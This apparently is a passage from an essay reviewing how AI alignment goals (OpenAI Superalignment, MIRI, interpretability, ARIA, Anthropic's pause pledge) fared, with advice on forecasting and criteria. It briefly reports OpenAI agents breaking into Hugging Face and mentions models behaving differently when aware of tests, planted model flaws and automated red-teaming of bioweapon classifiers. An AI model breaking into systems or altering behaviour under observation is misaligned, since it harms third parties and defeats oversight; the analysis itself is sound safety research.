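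Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a buffer between results that staff must report and results that halt the work. Here, staff could be required to report to the board if agent D committed four violations, which would give the board time to prepare before a later test reached seven. The dates matter as much as the numbers, because without them a team can always say it hasn't succeeded yet.

Before each test, the team should also write down how likely it thinks a pass is. *rTaste* (2026) describes a version of this exercise in which six AI models set a pass threshold for each experiment they proposed and forecast whether the result would meet it. The models' own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage over a judge that saw only the original paper and the written plans. A team that keeps a record of its forecasts can check whether they are reliable before using them for a larger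 decision.

Each criterion should also specify what to give up, such as a training method or the deadline. Dropping a training method doesn't mean dropping the goal, and the goal may still be achievable later if the deadline is withdrawn. For the bank, the deadline matters most. If its contract repeats the developer's criterion for agent D, the bank will know by the end of November 2027 that it should keep its payments staff, more than a year before it planned to rely on the agents.

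## What happened to alignment goals that were adopted

Several organisations have committed people, money or their reputations to ambitious alignment goals, and most have since changed course. A project's early mistakes look obvious once we know how it ended, so it is fairer to ask what a careful reader could have noticed when the organisation announced it.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

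OpenAI said that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent AI, that current techniques would not be enough, and that the team might fail. It would count a solution as a success only if it came with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. The company was still optimistic because some ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models.

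None of these reasons explains why the work should take four years. Leike said at the time that AI might develop very quickly and that he would rather have a solution too soon than too late. The deadline therefore reflected when people might need a solution, and is weak evidence of how soon they could have one.

Critics at the launch mostly doubted the science. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), the blogger Zvi argued that an AI able to do alignment research would already be dangerous, so the team would have to solve much of the problem before completing its first stage. He also warned that if each AI then aligned a more capable successor, errors could build up as in a game of telephone. He wanted OpenAI to say what it would do if the effort failed.

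Yudkowsky asked how the team would know if it was failing. Leike replied that it would measure progress on each part of the research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. Zvi objected that good behaviour from GPT-5 might reveal nothing about a superintelligent system. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with many of Leike's arguments for optimism, but thought Leike was counting successes that anyone would have expected and leaving out comparable disappointments. Shapira rejected the project's premise in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

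OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Even Zvi called this a real and meaningful commitment. But the promise was ambiguous. Suppose the company had secured enough computers to do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading of the promise | Units in each of the four years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of that capacity every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 |
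| A fifth of one year's capacity, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| The same amount, mostly at the end | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 |

If the company's annual use started at 100 units and doubled every year, it would use 1,500 units over the period. The promise would amount to 5.3% of that total on the first reading and 1.3% on the others.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining staff to other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said it never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that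 his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The team published the weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small model supervised a larger one. But one source told Kahn that a shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start.

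In July 2023, nobody could have predicted the boardroom crisis, but any reader could have noticed that the announcement gave no schedule for the computing power and named nobody who could enforce the promise. The most useful check would have been to estimate separately whether the goal was feasible and whether OpenAI would keep trying. If it had published the team's share of computing power every quarter, outsiders could have seen the shortfall within months. The scientific objections may also have been right, but the project ended too early to test them.

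### What OpenAI aims at now

After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would rely heavily on rigorous testing and on learning from evidence. OpenAI later adopted a new goal with a deadline, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company is making strong progress towards it. Three months earlier, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote more cautiously that AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by that date.

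In 2023, OpenAI wanted to build an AI alignment researcher. It now wants to build a general AI researcher that can also work on alignment. Zvi had worried at the launch that the first project would really be an effort to build a general AI researcher. OpenAI justifies the new goal by arguing that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI systems' help to make progress fast enough. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear automated research will speed up other AI capabilities more than alignment. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't assume alignment will keep pace.

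The original deadline would have fallen in July 2027. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, at least without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI still has an alignment team. Its job advertisement for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment* says the team works to keep systems controllable and auditable as they become more capable, and that the team's priorities change with evidence, risks and the organisation's needs.

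Leike now works at Anthropic and still supports the two-stage plan from 2023, though the original team no longer exists. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that automated audits found much less misbehaviour in the models Anthropic released in late 2025 than in those from six months earlier. He thinks an automated alignment researcher is in sight, and that people will be able to check its work because alignment research is their own area of expertise. But he says the central problem, supervising models whose actions people can't understand, is still unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 working on hard tasks that have no clear score, but made little progress. Nobody yet knows whether the plan's second stage can work.

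### MIRI's research directions

In 2017, MIRI began a new research programme with the broader goal of clearing up enough basic confusion about alignment for people to think clearly about the risks before AI became powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) calls this "deconfusion" and compares it to the history of infinity. In 1700, even the best mathematicians got confused when they tried to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Later mathematicians developed clear concepts that students can now learn.

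In its new work, MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their numbers in many small steps, with a foundation for AI designed from the start to be transparent. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to test some deeper alignment problems in software.

MIRI had some reason for hope. An earlier version of the work had been running for about three years and kept leading to new questions. While working on it, Soares had solved the original version of an older problem on MIRI's agenda. But he admitted that, for now, people had to judge the programme's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. MIRI also kept most of the research secret by default, so few outsiders could assess even the arguments.

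The institute planned to hire about ten researchers over two years, and had added eight by the end of 2019. In 2020 it spent a little over $7.4 million in total, including on other research and on moving staff during the pandemic. According to *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, its funding situation was good.

At the end of 2019, MIRI thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed by its concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They stopped partly because progress was too slow, since a method that arrived after powerful AI would be of little use. MIRI's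 *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said the institute would scale back the work and look for approaches more likely to succeed.

MIRI deserves credit for stopping the work and saying so publicly while it still had money. Some staff kept trying to rescue it, but MIRI recognised that this would take time away from looking for better plans.

A written list of expected results would have helped. Soares wrote in 2018 that many at MIRI had a view of which short-term achievements would show progress. If MIRI had recorded a few of these with dates and shown them to two or three outsiders in confidence, the disappointment of 2019 might have led to a decision sooner. The list might also have helped explain the failure. For example, if a second team had repeated a failed experiment and succeeded, that would have suggested that the first team had carried it out badly. A reader in 2018 could have seen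 that success would be hard to recognise, though not that the research would fail.

Malo Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (January 2024) that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That claim is much too broad for the failure of one programme to support, but MIRI was already pessimistic about most other approaches in 2020, for reasons other than its own failure.

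### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic, the company he runs, aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The evidence was encouraging but incomplete. Researchers had found more than 30 million features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the 30 million were perhaps 3% of the total. Researchers could also trace some of a model's reasoning. For example, when a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see it get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In a blind test, teams looked for a flaw planted in a model, and some of the teams that found it had used interpretability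 tools.

Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal of detecting most problems may be an easier standard, so the two statements don't contradict each other. But a reader who wanted to rely on 2027 should have noticed that his confident forecast was for a later date.

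The goal also didn't say how to count "most model problems". Suppose researchers know of 20 kinds of problem and their tools detect 15 of them, or 75%. If the model has another 20 kinds that nobody has thought of, and the tools would detect 2 of those, the true share is 17 out of 40, or about 43%. The company could honestly announce success based on the first count while its tools missed most kinds of problem.

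Amodei said Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups in the field, but gave no figures. Anthropic has less than three months left to meet the deadline if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and less than fifteen if it means by the end of the year.

So far, interpretability seems to have a supporting role at Anthropic. In January 2026, Leike described automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, as the company's best overall measure of alignment. Researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate how much its awareness of being tested affected the results. In its roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of including interpretability findings in its "alignment assessments" and checking its methods on deliberately misaligned models. It retired the goal in October 2026, the month it was due. That doesn't show whether Anthropic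 met the goal, but readers can check the documents that describe its models and their risks, where it promised to publish the findings.

Many researchers had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from this ambitious goal over the previous year. The team would now choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress on proxy tasks.

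Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability was not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He said he used to believe it was. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

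In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as an example. Researchers wanted to change how a Claude model behaved when it suspected a test, and simply adjusting its internal activity worked better than more complex methods. This suggests a check that researchers could have made much earlier. Before spending years on a complete explanation of a model, they can test whether partial explanations already do better than the simplest alternative on a practical task.

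Nanda's change of mind carries some weight because he had helped build the field and had reasons to defend it. But it is one team's judgement about current methods, and Amodei reached a more hopeful conclusion from many of the same results. They also had somewhat different aims. Anthropic could meet its goal even if nobody ever reverse-engineers a model completely, just as a doctor can find most tumours with a scanner without understanding every cell.

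### Formal guarantees

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to pursue a version of guaranteed safe AI, which had been proposed that same year. David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, led the programme. The plan was for AI to help experts write the models and proofs, and for the resulting systems to run in areas such as electricity grids.

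By then, engineers had proved important properties of some real software, including a small operating system kernel called seL4. They could do this because a program has an exact definition, but nobody had a comparably exact model of a hospital or a city.

A proof that an AI system meets a goal depends on the accuracy of the world model it uses. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the world model leaves out something important. If it does, the proven limit may not hold, so the overall chance of a violation could be as high as about 2%, and a better proof would not lower it. A model of a payment system could be good enough to prove that software blocks every transfer above £10,000, but to prove that an agent never misleads a customer, engineers would also need a model of what customers believe.

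ARIA had planned to fund a new organisation to develop specialised AI for the programme, but general-purpose models were becoming much better at mathematics and programming without ARIA's help. In late 2025, the agency appears to have shifted its focus to the tools people need to write and check models, specifications and proofs. Because it had divided the funding into phases, it could drop a later phase without closing the programme.

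If so, part of the plan became obsolete because other developers were already supplying what it would have produced. The goal itself remains open. In 2024, a reviewer could have asked which components would probably exist by 2027 even if ARIA did nothing, and asked again before each new phase. The exact speed of progress was hard to predict, but large companies were clearly already working on AI for mathematics. Judging whether a world model is accurate enough is harder, and requires a separate test for each use.

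### Anthropic's pledge to pause

An organisation can also promise what it will do if it misses a safety goal. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training or holding back a model if the model's capabilities outpaced the company's safeguards.

Anthropic could revise the policy containing the pledge, and it warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Many people nevertheless took the pledge as a promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. A careful reader could have found the warning and seen that no law required Anthropic's rivals to stop.

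Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Supporters at Anthropic argued that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and welcomed the move towards outside review.

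The case for dropping the pledge depends on what rivals would do during a pause. Suppose AI developers together create a 5% chance of catastrophe in a year, of which Anthropic accounts for 1 percentage point and its rivals for 4. If Anthropic pauses, its 1 point disappears. The rivals' share might rise as they take its customers, or fall if they feel less pressure to hurry. The pause reduces the total risk as long as the rivals' share stays below 5 points. Nobody knows whether it would, and a company that profits from continuing has a reason to assume it wouldn't.

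Zvi reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks the new version of the policy effectively preserves its goals, but Zvi disagrees. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but it also decides whether the argument is good, and Zvi thinks a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. He accepts that nobody can yet list every red line, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company can't name any.

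This criticism is fair about the pledge, but it doesn't show that keeping the pledge would have made the world safer. That depends on what rivals would have done. A shared rule would suit both sides better, and Pachocki, at OpenAI, now calls for safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce.

A developer that pledges to pause also needs to specify what will stop. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted its Astra model further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. According to OpenAI, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the work it analysed fell by 59.2% in the following week. But the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction, so the total hardly fell.

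In 2023, the most useful check would have been to ask who could change the pledge, how much notice they had to give, and what Anthropic would do if a rival went ahead first. The revision clause partly covered the last point. An organisation planning around the pledge should have treated it as Anthropic's current intention.

### Two goals that companies say they met

People write more about broken promises than kept ones, so this section looks at two goals that developers recently declared complete, though neither is strictly an alignment goal.

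One goal on Anthropic's roadmap was for its internal red-teaming to produce more substantial findings overall than the outsiders it had been paying to get past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic reports that its automated system tried the same 8 questions against 3 generations of classifier, beating the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matching it in the other. The company says the system took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the outsiders. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had chosen a comparison that was hard to adjust afterwards.

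OpenAI says that by September 2026 it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it had announced the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Under a stricter definition, the same results could have counted as a failure.

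Both goals had deadlines about a year away and involved work that people could already measure, whereas the better-known goals required discoveries that nobody knew how to make.

### Comparing the cases

| Goal | What happened | How to classify it | What a reader could have asked at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core challenges of superintelligence alignment by July 2027 | The team ended after ten months, reportedly without the promised computing power | Underfunded, then abandoned in its original form | What does 20% mean, and who can enforce it? |
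| MIRI: find a transparent foundation for AI | Its leaders gave up on it as their main work after about four years | Abandoned after a serious attempt | What results should we see by next year? |
| Anthropic: detect most model problems by 2027 | Work continues | Undecided | Most of which problems? |
| Google DeepMind: reverse-engineer models | The team chose more practical aims | Abandoned because progress looked too hard | Does partial understanding already beat simpler methods? |
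| ARIA: AI with mathematical guarantees | The programme appears to have shifted towards tools | Partly obsolete method, goal still open | What will others build anyway? |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | The company withdrew the pledge | Abandoned by choice | Who can change the promise, and when? |

No one showed that any of these goals was impossible to meet. The best evidence of difficulty comes from MIRI and Google DeepMind, where skilled people tried for years and then changed their minds. Even so, MIRI could not tell whether the theory or its own work was at fault. Anthropic could have kept its pledge to pause, so its withdrawal is evidence about what the company was willing to give up.

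A failure is stronger evidence that a goal is infeasible when people tried harder to meet it. Suppose a goal has a 40% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, a well-funded project would meet it 60% of the time, while a project without enough computers would meet it only 5% of the time. If the well-funded project fails, the chance that the goal is feasible falls to about 21%. If the underfunded project fails, it falls only to about 39%. The end of the Superalignment team is therefore very weak evidence about whether its goal was feasible, though it should considerably affect how much we trust similar promises.

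Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk from misaligned AI depends strongly on how hard people try to reduce it. He estimates that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk to 7%. This is one person's judgement, but if he is roughly right, forecasting whether alignment is achievable partly means forecasting how much people will spend on it.

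A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading. Even if five independent and similar projects had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. These projects were neither independent nor similar. Two involve the same company, some of the people knew each other's work well, and one deadline hasn't arrived yet. They are also well known because their owners announced them publicly and journalists or bloggers followed them. A company that quietly met or dropped an alignment goal would not appear in the table.

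The cases also cannot show that better checks would have changed the outcome. OpenAI could have published an exact schedule for its computing power and then ignored it, and MIRI could have written down its milestones, met the early ones and still failed. To find out how much the checks help, someone would have to record which ones many organisations carried out before committing to a goal, then see how those goals turned out.
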